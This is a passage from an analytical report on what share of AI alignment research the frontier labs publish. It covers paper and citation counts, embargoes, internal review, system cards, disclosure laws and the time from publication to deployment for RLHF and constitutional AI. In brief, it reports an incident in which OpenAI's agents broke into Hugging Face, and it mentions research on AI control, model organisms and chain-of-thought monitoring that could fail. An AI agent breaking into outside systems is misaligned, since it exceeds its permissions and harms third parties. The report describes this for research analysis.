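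## The labs' share of papers and of citations

Publication counts also omit such engineers, so they measure only the labs' share of public research, not how much alignment work goes on inside the labs. But they cover thousands of papers instead of a handful of careers.

Estimates of the companies' share of safety papers range from about 1% to 37%. Most of the spread comes from differences in which papers are included in the total. The rest comes largely from differences in how papers are counted when their authors work at different organizations.

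### How to credit a shared paper

Suppose a year's alignment research consisted of three papers. Two OpenAI researchers and two people at Stanford wrote the first, with a Stanford student as lead author. Nine university researchers wrote the second with one adviser from Google DeepMind. Six Anthropic employees wrote the third.

All three papers have an author at a lab, so counting every paper with a lab author gives the labs 100%. Fractional authorship credits each institution with its share of a paper's authors. The labs get half of the Stanford student's paper, a tenth of the one with the DeepMind adviser and all of Anthropic's, for a total of 1.6 papers out of 3, or 53%. Lead attribution credits the whole paper to the organisation that seems to have led the work, which gives the labs only Anthropic's paper, or 33%.

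Counting every paper with at least one lab author measures how much research the labs take part in. Fractional authorship comes closer to measuring effort, though it gives a supervisor who commented on a draft as much credit as the student who ran the experiments. Lead attribution is meant to credit whoever did most of the work, but somebody has to judge who that was. If lab researchers began advising more student projects, the labs' share would rise sharply in a count of papers with any lab author, slightly under fractional authorship and not at all under lead attribution.

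### Five companies and six universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) gives the highest estimate of the labs' share of papers. It compares Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, NYU, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington), using papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies had 383 of the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, or 33%. Under fractional authorship, which divides credit for each paper among its authors, they had 255 of 693, or 37%.

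The fractional total is smaller because Strauss and colleagues leave out the credit for co-authors at other institutions. This reduces the universities' count by 45% and the companies' by 33%, which raises the companies' share. The university papers evidently had a larger proportion of outside co-authors.

Strauss and colleagues gave each author only one affiliation, choosing one of their eleven institutions where possible if an author listed several. A paper on which Roger Grosse listed both Toronto and Anthropic would count as Anthropic's, because Toronto is not among the six universities. If Samuel Bowman listed both NYU and Anthropic, which are both in the sample, it is unclear from the published method which would get the credit.

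The method for finding papers also differed between academia and the labs. Most papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research, and had to contain a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, partly using Delaney and colleagues' list. They counted everything from these two sites, including research blog posts, as generative AI research. A Berkeley paper on how robots infer what people want could be left out because it lacked a keyword, while an Anthropic post on a similar question would be included.

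Other choices lowered the companies' count. Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website, and they excluded system cards, the long reports that developers publish with new models and that often describe safety tests. To find safety papers, they searched for words such as "alignment", "privacy" and "bias", then had a language model check the results. Their definition of safety includes fairness, data protection and public policy, so it is much wider than alignment.

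The choice of institutions affects the companies' share more than any of this. The sample has no universities outside the United States, no non-profits and no government institutes. Its six universities averaged about 130 safety papers each, and adding six equally productive ones would cut the companies' share from 33% to 19%. The sample also includes Meta and Microsoft, which are not among the main frontier labs in this history.

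The row labelled "All Generative AI" in the data appears to exclude safety papers, which could mislead readers about how much of each group's research concerns safety. The row lists 6,104 university papers and 2,157 company papers, which add up to the stated total of 9,439 only if the 1,178 safety papers are added. With those included, safety papers make up about 12% of the university total and 15% of the company total.

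With the same correction, the companies produced 27% of all the generative AI papers in the sample, compared with 33% of the safety papers. So they were somewhat more prominent in safety than in generative AI as a whole, at least among these eleven institutions.

### Who gets the citations

The companies have a much larger lead in citations. The figures below, from Strauss and colleagues, cover all generative AI research and count both papers and citations by fractional authorship.

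| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

The five companies wrote 30% of these papers and received 60% of the citations. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote 21% and received 48%. Google DeepMind alone had more citations than the four most cited universities combined.

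In safety research, Strauss and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in that order, each had far more citations than any of the six universities. Their lead came mainly from papers on alignment and on testing models before release. Only Google DeepMind published more safety papers than each of the universities.

A few papers can account for much of a lead like this. The dataset lacks the citations for InstructGPT, the 2022 paper in which OpenAI described using human feedback to make GPT-3 follow instructions. Strauss and colleagues put its citations at about 13,000, more than MIT's total. Including them would raise OpenAI's average from 278 citations per paper to about 480. The five companies' share of all citations would rise only from 60% to 63%, but their share of safety citations would rise more, because there are far fewer safety papers.

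Strauss and colleagues also tested whether companies had more highly cited papers only because they chose popular topics. They used a logistic regression to estimate a paper's chance of being among the 1% most cited, based on its safety category, whether it came from a company or a university, and the combination of the two. The chance was at most 1 or 2% for university papers and up to about 9% for company papers. Strauss and colleagues describe this as a 4.5-fold increase in the odds.

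Broad topic therefore doesn't seem to explain the companies' lead. But the top 1% of 9,439 papers is only about 94 papers, spread across eight safety categories and a ninth for everything else, each split between companies and universities. A few papers could greatly change the estimate for any one combination of category and institution type. The formula also has no term for a paper's age, so it can't separate the effect of working at a company from the effect of publishing earlier.

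Even if this result held up, it would not show that lab researchers do better work. Labs can publish their strongest results and keep the rest private, which would raise their average citations per paper. Other researchers also have to cite a lab's paper when they build on its model or compare their own method with it. Strauss and colleagues note that citations don't measure originality, and that universities often establish the ideas that companies later apply. Citations do show whose papers other researchers refer to most often, and by that measure the labs have far more influence than their number of papers suggests.

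### Every paper at three conferences

A 2026 dataset avoids the problem of choosing institutions in advance by including all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading general machine learning conferences. A language model sorted each paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract. The safety class covers risks from frontier models and from misalignment. Papers on fairness or the truthfulness of models mostly went into other classes, so this definition of safety is narrower than that of Strauss and colleagues.

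| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The compilers then searched the full texts of about 2,300 safety papers for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. Google DeepMind had an author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together the three labs took part in at most 232 papers, or about 10% of the total, and fewer if any labs shared a paper. The compilers estimate that they missed around a tenth of the affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the maximum to only about 11%.

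Google DeepMind has 42 papers under lead attribution, or just under 2%. It ranks third, behind the mentoring programme MATS (48) and Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal (46). OpenAI and Anthropic rank lower, so each led at most 42 papers, and the three labs together led at most 126, or about 5.5%.

Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, but other organisations led 65 of them. This is partly because MATS pairs some of its fellows with mentors from the company. If a fellow writes a paper with a Google DeepMind mentor, MATS gets the lead credit, even if the paper mentions MATS only in its acknowledgements. A company gets the lead credit only if its own researchers led the paper. The compilers say they were deliberately lenient towards non-corporate organisations, and that this helped Mila in particular.

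Crediting each paper to its lead author's institution probably understates the labs' influence on which questions people study. Crediting a lab whenever any author works there overstates it, because the lab gets a whole paper even if its employee only helped with one experiment.

The growth in safety papers came mostly from people with no visible tie to the established safety field. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had a connection to an organisation or funder on the compilers' list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, or 16%. A single paper would move the 2019 share by 11 percentage points, but the fall does not depend on that year. About 600 papers had such a connection over the whole period, so the share for 2019 to 2025 combined was roughly a third, about twice the 2026 share.

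This decline does not necessarily mean that the labs' share fell, because the list includes non-profits, fellowships and funders as well as companies. A grant from a philanthropic foundation was enough for a paper to count as connected. The 804 unconnected papers in 2026 aren't necessarily academic, because the compilers did not sort their authors by type of employer. But if the list covers the three labs' papers properly, the labs took part in at most 16% of the 2026 total.

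### What the conferences miss

Conference proceedings leave out much of what the labs publish. A doctoral student needs accepted papers to find an academic job, and so usually submits finished work to a conference. A lab employee needs them less and can reach most of the field by posting the work on the company's website.

Anthropic publishes its research in several outlets. *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, by Lennart Finke, estimated safety's share of each lab's output from 86 items on Anthropic's website, 59 on OpenAI's blog and 233 in DeepMind's publications index. Finke found that safety's share of Anthropic's output was falling. A reader objected that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched, and gave 15 examples, including the findings of a joint evaluation exercise with OpenAI. This omission could explain part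 of the fall.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers also publish on their own site, Transformer Circuits. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of close to 4,000 papers, most found by following citations from about 350 starting papers. The database missed two Transformer Circuits papers. A former member of the interpretability team commented that the versions on arXiv, the main preprint server, had almost no citations. A citation count based on those versions would miss much of the attention the work received.

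Some subjects barely appear at conferences. Only 9 of the 2,328 safety papers concern control, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. Another 5 concern model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the fault. Anthropic and non-profits actively research both subjects. One of the 15 posts on the reader's list described an open-source replication of a model organism.

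*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a hand-picked list, includes 21 outputs for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind and 13 for OpenAI, whereas Anthropic comes last of the three at the conferences. The review covers one year and is not presented as complete, but this reversal is what one would expect if Anthropic published a larger part of its safety work outside conferences.

Searching the labs' own websites only partly solves the problem. Delaney and colleagues searched for papers linked from company sites and for preprints with certain keywords in their titles. Readers later pointed out missing work, and the team acknowledged that most of it had fitted neither search. They left it out because adding only the papers that readers happened to notice would have made the companies harder to compare.

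Conference counts also miss work from outside the labs. Non-profits publish many reports and blog posts, and universities produce workshop papers and preprints that no conference accepts. As with the headcounts, correcting for the missing work would raise the labs' share only if conferences miss a larger proportion of the labs' work than of everyone else's. If the three labs had produced three times as many papers as the conferences show, and everyone else no more than the conferences show, the labs' share would be about 25%, still below the 33% that Strauss and colleagues found for five companies.

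Anyone making such a correction has to decide how to compare a ten-page paper with a short post about a failed experiment. Conferences at least hold papers to a minimum standard, but the newcomer to the field who built the database of 4,000 papers judged most of them insubstantial and blamed academic incentives to publish. That is one person's impression, but it is a reason not to treat a university's larger number of papers as proof of a larger contribution.

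### A much broader definition

The labs' share almost disappears under a broad enough definition of safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, trained a machine learning model to find articles on safety, security and related concerns across a very large collection of research. *How we define AI safety* explains that ETO invented its own definition because no authoritative one exists. The model's first results included groups of articles on gender bias, data poisoning and explainable machine learning. The model produces some false positives, so the totals are estimates.

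The latest figures, in ETO's *AI safety*, cover English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. American organisations had authors on 11,829 of them, or 21%, which implies a total of about 56,000. Google had authors on 363, about 0.6% of the total. It published more than any other company but ranked seventh among all organisations, behind Carnegie Mellon with 646 and Tsinghua University with 588.

OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the ten companies with the most articles. Baidu ranked tenth with 76, so OpenAI and Anthropic each had at most that many, and together with Google they had at most about 1% of the total. The top ten companies combined had at most 3%. This definition covers much more than the safety of language models, as shown by the company in eighth place, Robert Bosch, a German car parts and engineering company.

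Google again does much better on citations. Its articles averaged about 200 each, compared with 90 for Carnegie Mellon and 71 for Stanford. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* defines highly cited articles as the top 10% in each publication year. Google had 119 of these, or about 2%, which is more than three times its share of all the articles. They make up a third of Google's own output, when 10% would be average.

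Google's rank in ETO's counts of AI safety articles has changed with each edition. In *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, universities led the count and Google came first only among highly cited articles. Google ranked first overall in the 2018 to 2023 edition and seventh in the 2019 to 2024 edition.

Most of that last drop probably comes from changes in the data. The two most recent editions share five of their six years, so Google's output would have had to change implausibly fast to explain it. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, the latest edition has more accurate data on authors' affiliations and an expanded classification of research fields. Such changes can alter the organisations' rankings even without new publications.

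The field's spread to other countries would also tend to reduce Google's share, even if Google published more every year. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of safety articles with American authors grew by 66%, while the number with Chinese authors grew by 365% and the number with Indian authors grew by 1,481%, from a small base.

### Whether the labs' share has risen

These counts don't show whether the labs' share rose after 2020. Nobody appears to have published the labs' share of safety papers for each year from 2020 to 2025. Strauss and colleagues combine more than five years in their totals, and ETO combines six. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* provides a baseline but stops in 2020, and it splits credit differently from all the later counts.

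The data files for the conference dataset are public and offer the best starting point for a time series. But the early years would be hard to use. With 26 safety papers in 2020 and 31 in 2021, each paper accounts for between 3 and 4 percentage points. If the language model misclassified two or three papers, the labs' share could appear to rise or fall by 10 points. The totals for the whole period are little guide to those years, because about nine in ten safety papers date from 2024 or later.

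The proportion of connected papers fell from 5 of 9 in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026, so the labs' share was at most 56% in 2019 and at most 16% in 2026. These limits do not establish whether the labs' share rose or fell, since it could have fallen from 40% to 10% or risen from 5% to 15%.

Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the number of generative AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. This does not establish that the labs' share of alignment papers shrank, because the data cover generative AI in general and also show notable falls at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington.

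That apparent fall is hard to reconcile with other counts for the same two years. The three conferences accepted 35% more papers in 2024 than in 2023. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) collected 51% more preprints on AI, and universities contribute the most to that literature. Some of the fall may therefore come from gaps in the OpenAlex data, such as recent papers that the database had not yet matched to an institution. Google DeepMind's steeper drop could still reflect a real change in what it publishes. Strauss and colleagues found that work on alignment and testing accelerated within the companies' safety research.

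The table gives the companies' share under each definition. Dashes mark figures that the published totals do not allow one to calculate.

| Papers counted | Companies counted | Rule for credit | Share of papers | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers from eleven institutions, 2020 to March 2025 (Strauss and colleagues) | Five companies | Any author | 33% | – |
| The same | Five companies | Fractional | 37% | – |
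| All generative AI papers from the same institutions | Five companies | Fractional | 30% | 60% |
| The same | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | Fractional | 21% | 48% |
| Safety papers at three conferences, 2019 to 2026 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | Any author | At most 10% | – |
| The same | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | Lead | At most 5.5% | – |
| The same | Google DeepMind | Any author | 5% | – |
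| The same | Google DeepMind | Lead | 2% | – |
| Safety articles, broad definition, 2019 to 2024 (ETO) | Ten most prolific companies | Any author | At most 3% | – |
| The same | Google | Any author | 0.6% | – |
| The most cited 10% of those articles | Google | Any author | 2% | – |

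## What the labs publish, delay and withhold

How far these shares misrepresent the labs' research depends on how much the labs withhold and which subjects they are most reluctant to write about.

### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney and colleagues compiled the most detailed inventory of the labs' safety research, though it is now dated. They found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They judged each paper's relevance from its title and abstract, reading further if they were unsure, and put it in the single category that fitted best.

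The first version of the inventory left out some relevant papers because of faults in the code that searched for preprints. Delaney and colleagues finished a corrected version in September 2024, but in it they list 19 papers on interpretability and then attribute 12 of 17 to Anthropic. The 17 may be left over from the first version. With either total, Anthropic seems to have written more than half.

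Improving human feedback was the largest category, with 31 papers (39% of the total). It covers refinements of RLHF and more speculative ideas such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human judges which is right. Interpretability came second with 24%. Another 10 papers were about robustness (keeping a model's behaviour acceptable on unusual or hostile inputs), and 9 were about testing models for dangerous properties. The remaining 11 were spread over five subjects. No paper was mainly about controlling models that might be misaligned, or about the risks of AI systems interacting with each other.

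Because these numbers might poorly reflect the research the companies were doing, Delaney and colleagues also considered how each kind of work could help a company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulation and the usefulness of its products. RLHF helps with all three, since it makes a chatbot less offensive, less likely to produce illegal content and more helpful to customers. Debate is too far from practical use to offer much yet. Research on stopping AI systems from seeking power has even weaker commercial appeal, because most of the danger lies in future systems and agents designed not to seek power might be less effective at pursuing a customer's goals.

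Delaney and colleagues deliberately left the values of the companies' staff and leaders out of this analysis, which may explain why one of their predictions looks doubtful. They did not expect companies to gain much more reason to study three neglected subjects: model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and systems designed to be safe from the start. Anthropic has since done a good deal of work on model organisms.

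They also listed reasons to keep safety research private. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, and competitors could copy it or foreign governments might use it. Some results would help attackers get around a model's defences. Writing a paper also takes time, and a company may not think it worth the trouble.

These reasons affect some subjects more than others. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability research fairly safe to publish and robustness research especially likely to stay private. If, for example, the labs published 90% of their interpretability projects but only 30% of their robustness projects, the 19 interpretability papers would represent about 21 projects and the 10 robustness papers about 33. Robustness would then be the larger subject despite having fewer papers.

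### A newer count by title

Finke's *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, from January 2026, is more recent but much cruder. It covers posts from OpenAI since 2016 and from Anthropic since 2021, but papers from DeepMind only since 2023. Finke found that safety's share of output fell at Anthropic and rose slightly at OpenAI and DeepMind. He suggested that Anthropic might be doing as much safety research as before while publishing more about products such as its coding tool, Claude Code.

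Finke classified each item by giving its title to one of Google's Gemini models and asking for the probabilities that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. A title can be a poor guide to what a paper contributes. "Let's Verify Step by Step", for example, is an OpenAI paper about checking a model's mathematical reasoning, and its title doesn't suggest that OpenAI also saw the method as a contribution to alignment.

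Finke then rounded each probability to yes or no, so three posts that each had a 40% chance of being about safety would count as zero safety posts, although the best estimate would be 1.2. The samples are also small, and Finke noted that the confidence intervals for the three companies overlapped or nearly did.

The labs don't publish an even sample of their work, a larger problem that better classification would not solve. A commenter pointed out that DeepMind does far more research on scientific applications than the other two, and that labs are happy to publish science but keep most of their work on language models' capabilities private. DeepMind's safety share therefore looks low partly because it publishes so much about other things. A lab that stopped publishing capabilities research could raise its safety share to 100% without doing any more safety research.

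Finke had assumed that labs would publish successful results after about six months. A commenter replied that labs rarely share research that improves frontier models, although many still publish commercially useful safety work.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the aim was to protect the company's competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) reports that the changes included a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI.

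DeepMind reportedly blocked some papers altogether. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini and comparisons in which Gemini did badly. In some cases, DeepMind also stopped researchers from publishing vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, to avoid looking hostile. Those systems included OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

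DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community. ITdaily reports that the company acknowledged a change in policy, which followed DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, another Google AI group.

A count of papers that covers several years will include one embargoed for six months, but a blocked paper never enters the published record. If the blocked papers are mostly the unflattering ones, the record will also make Gemini look safer than DeepMind's own researchers know it to be.

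The rules may have affected where researchers choose to work. One told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was "a career killer", and others gave the restrictions as their reason for leaving. Nolan cites figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, showing that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki thinks the publication rules contributed to the decline. It is hard to tell how much, because competitors were also offering very large pay packages and shares in companies about to go public. A quarter of those who left in the latest 12 months went to Anthropic, which suggests that many were not looking for an academic's freedom to publish.

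### Review at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing and to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress in that area. In these statements, both companies treated safety research as the part to share, but neither promised to publish any particular result.

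A former OpenAI employee gave a less encouraging account in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, describing an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. He said most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look rather than its quality. This affected which projects people started, he said, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper the company may not approve. The article also cites a former OpenAI researcher who said claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

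These accounts come from anonymous former employees and don't show how many papers OpenAI stopped or delayed. Its economists have made similar complaints. Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, relays a Wired report that at least two members of the economic research team quit over the company's growing reluctance to publish unwelcome findings. Although economic forecasts are not alignment research, critics can use either against a company.

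If researchers avoid projects they don't expect to be able to publish, even a complete archive of a lab's drafts would understate the effect of review, because it would leave out the experiments they decided not to run.

### Whether safety papers are exempt

The accounts of DeepMind's policy mention no exemption for safety research. Without one, a rule about commercially valuable techniques would cover a training method that makes Gemini both safer and more useful, and a rule about product weaknesses would cover a study showing that Gemini deceives its users.

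DeepMind has nevertheless continued to publish a lot of safety research. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025), in his newsletter *Import AI 407*, praised DeepMind's long paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* for being honest about misalignment. The paper came out within days of the Financial Times report, but it sets out a research strategy, which would help a competitor less than a post-training recipe would.

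Safety researchers Finke knew at DeepMind told him that it had become harder to get resources or permission to publish. A member of another DeepMind team was more reassuring. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, Google was moving 90 people who assess its models' risks into its public-policy division, and Helen King, the executive in charge of them, said Google would continue to support outside publication of their research.

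Safety papers probably go through the same review as capabilities papers but are approved more easily. Abstract research and research on problems common to all models should have the least trouble. Papers that reveal how a lab trains its current product, or how that product fails, should have the most. These papers would also be the most useful for working out when a lab adopted a technique.

### Blogs and informal posts

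As formal review tightened, the labs also opened new outlets. OpenAI launched an alignment blog in December 2025. OpenAI's *Hello World* said the blog was for ideas too early, narrow or fast-moving for a full paper, including work the company would not otherwise have published. In *Announcing OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, Bashkansky (2025) described joining the alignment team that January and finding more safety research than expected. Much of it was too short or informal for the company's main blog and had no other outlet.

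So OpenAI was doing alignment research that earlier counts could not have included, partly because it had no suitable place to publish it. Anthropic already had an alignment blog. DeepMind's researchers post informal results on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites popular in the field. In the comments on Bashkansky's announcement, one DeepMind researcher argued that a company website would help the company's reputation more than it would help readers.

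OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* has since published posts ranging from a method for finding the most informative data for safety tests to an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Labs can explain training methods in detail on blogs like these without disclosing whether any released model uses them, and readers need that information to date a method's adoption.

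### System cards and reports required by law

System cards are more useful for dating because each one describes a particular model at its release. They mostly report test results. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's architecture, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. The system card published with it described at length what testers had got the model to do. Cards sometimes name a safety method, and GPT-4's documents mentioned one that OpenAI did not explain in a full paper until the following year.

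Labs' reports on their models also sometimes arrive late. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments, according to Fortune (2025). But in early April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without a model card, Google's name for such a report. Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that more information was coming. OpenAI had published the card for its Deep Research model weeks after releasing the model. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of violating its safety commitments, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*.

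Some of this disclosure is now required by law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also report serious incidents to the state, but those reports are not public. The law lets developers redact trade secrets and doesn't require them to explain how they trained a model to behave as intended.

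The European Union's AI Act requires more disclosure about training, but mainly to regulators. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document their training methods and give the documents to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of the training data.

| Channel | What it reveals about training | What it reveals about tests |
|---|---|---|
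| Alignment blogs | Methods the company chooses to describe, whether or not a released model uses them | Methods and early results |
| System cards | Usually a general outline, occasionally a named safety method | Results for a particular model |
| Public reports under SB 53 | No required account of methods | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Documents under the AI Act | A public summary of the data, with methods available to regulators | Mostly available to regulators |

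The American requirements may not last. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* (late 2026), Wiblin criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. The bill would have stopped states from requiring developers to publish safety plans and tests or to report incidents, overriding most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. After an outcry, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that limited the states' powers.

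### Outsiders with access

Outside evaluators working within the labs can also learn what the labs know. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the idea that these evaluators should control their own findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that in early October the two companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this was generally true. It said that it let evaluators it had already worked with decide what to publish, but reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek approval over whole reports.

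METR and Redwood Research, two safety non-profits, investigated a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The investigators said they stood by their conclusions and that the cuts and edits removed nothing else important to them. They also acknowledged that fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

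Model architecture is especially sensitive. Anthropic offered METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees but excluded architectures because of the risk of leaks, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. This is a significant gap for alignment research because monitoring a model's chain of thought works only if the model writes out its reasoning. A new architecture could let it do more of that reasoning without writing it down, and outsiders who can't see the design may not know how much longer the method will work.

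The same article reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had raised this concern internally. OpenAI said the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for speaking out. The researchers denied leaking anything. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations.

Contracts can also discourage people from speaking after they leave. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* reports that some Google DeepMind staff in Britain had signed agreements never to criticise the company. In October 2026 a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. The company later said it had removed the lifetime restriction for new hires, but existing contracts stayed the same. British law protects some whistleblowing regardless of such clauses,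 but someone who wants to explain why a safety paper never appeared might still decide not to risk speaking.

### How missing papers distort the other evidence

If labs withhold more of their work over time, paper counts can hide growth in their share of alignment research. In a hypothetical case, researchers outside the labs always publish 90% of their alignment projects. At first the labs do a fifth of all projects and publish 80% of them. A few years later they do a third of all projects but publish only 40%. Their share of published papers is 18% in both years, so someone counting papers would see no migration, even though the labs' share of projects had grown by two-thirds.

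This is also why a fall in a lab's publications is weak evidence that the lab was doing less research. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence of such a fall between 2023 and 2024.

A six-month embargo can also turn a positive signed lag into a negative one. If DeepMind releases a model two months after finishing the paper on its training method, immediate publication puts the paper out two months before the model (a lag of plus 2), while the embargo puts it out four months after (minus 4). Under the embargo, outsiders use the model for four months before they can examine how it was trained.

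When labs withhold which methods they use, university research can look less useful than it is. If a lab uses a method from an academic paper in a released model and never says so, outsiders can't distinguish that paper from one that every lab ignored. The problem is probably worst for defences against misuse, because naming a defence tells attackers what they have to defeat.

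## Techniques that were published before they were used

Labs sometimes name the safety methods behind a released model. For a handful of alignment techniques, the record is good enough to show that a paper came out before the first known release of a model that used the technique. The estimated lags range from about three months to four and a half years.

### Learning from human preferences

The technique that became RLHF had the longest lag between publication and use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for training agents on tasks that people can judge but can't easily specify or demonstrate. A person watches two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent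 to maximise the predicted reward.

The reward model assumes that people choose between clips A and B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

where r(A) is the total predicted reward over clip A. If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that a person will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of someone's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

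"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) came from OpenAI and DeepMind, but it built on a long line of research on learning from human ratings and rankings. The paper says its algorithm follows the same basic approach as papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, which dealt with small problems and relied on hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues scaled the approach up to Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of moving parts. They also showed people short clips instead of whole runs, so although they collected about 100 times as many comparisons as the earlier work, they needed less than ten times as much human time.

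None of these experiments involved a language model. OpenAI researchers first tried the method on one, GPT-2, in 2019. In June 2020 the company opened its API, which let other businesses build on GPT-3. In January 2022, 55 months after the 2017 paper, it made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, the API's default model. The gap is at least a year shorter if one counts InstructGPT's earlier beta test.

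No company offered a general-purpose language model through an API for the first 36 of those months. Researchers in 2017 had no chatbot to improve, however closely they worked with the people training models. Later techniques reached users sooner partly because the labs already had products on sale and released new versions every few months.

The 55-month lag also depends on crediting the technique to the labs. The lag was nearly ten years if measured from Akrour and colleagues' 2012 paper, which came from outside the labs.

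### Constitutional AI

By late 2022 the labs had working systems for training on human feedback, and Anthropic's constitutional AI reused many of the same methods. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it. Developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. Next, an AI system compares pairs of answers using the same set of principles. Its choices replace human judgements of harmfulness in training the reward model.

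Anthropic posted *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* in December 2022 and released Claude three months later, on 14 March 2023. Anthropic did not name the method in its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude* (2023), but according to ETCentric's *Anthropic Takes Claude Chatbot Public After Months of Tests*, Ars Technica reported at the time that Claude's training had used it.

The lag between publication and use may be shorter. Anthropic said Notion, Quora and other partners had been testing Claude for several months. TechCrunch also reported a closed beta in late 2022, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches Claude, a Chatbot To Rival OpenAI's ChatGPT*. If Anthropic trained those versions in the same way, people outside the company were using models trained with the technique at about the time the paper came out, and possibly before. The paper clearly came before the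 release only if closed tests don't count as a release.

Anthropic still trains models this way. It published a new constitution in January 2026 and uses it to generate synthetic training data and rank responses (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*).

### Direct preference optimisation

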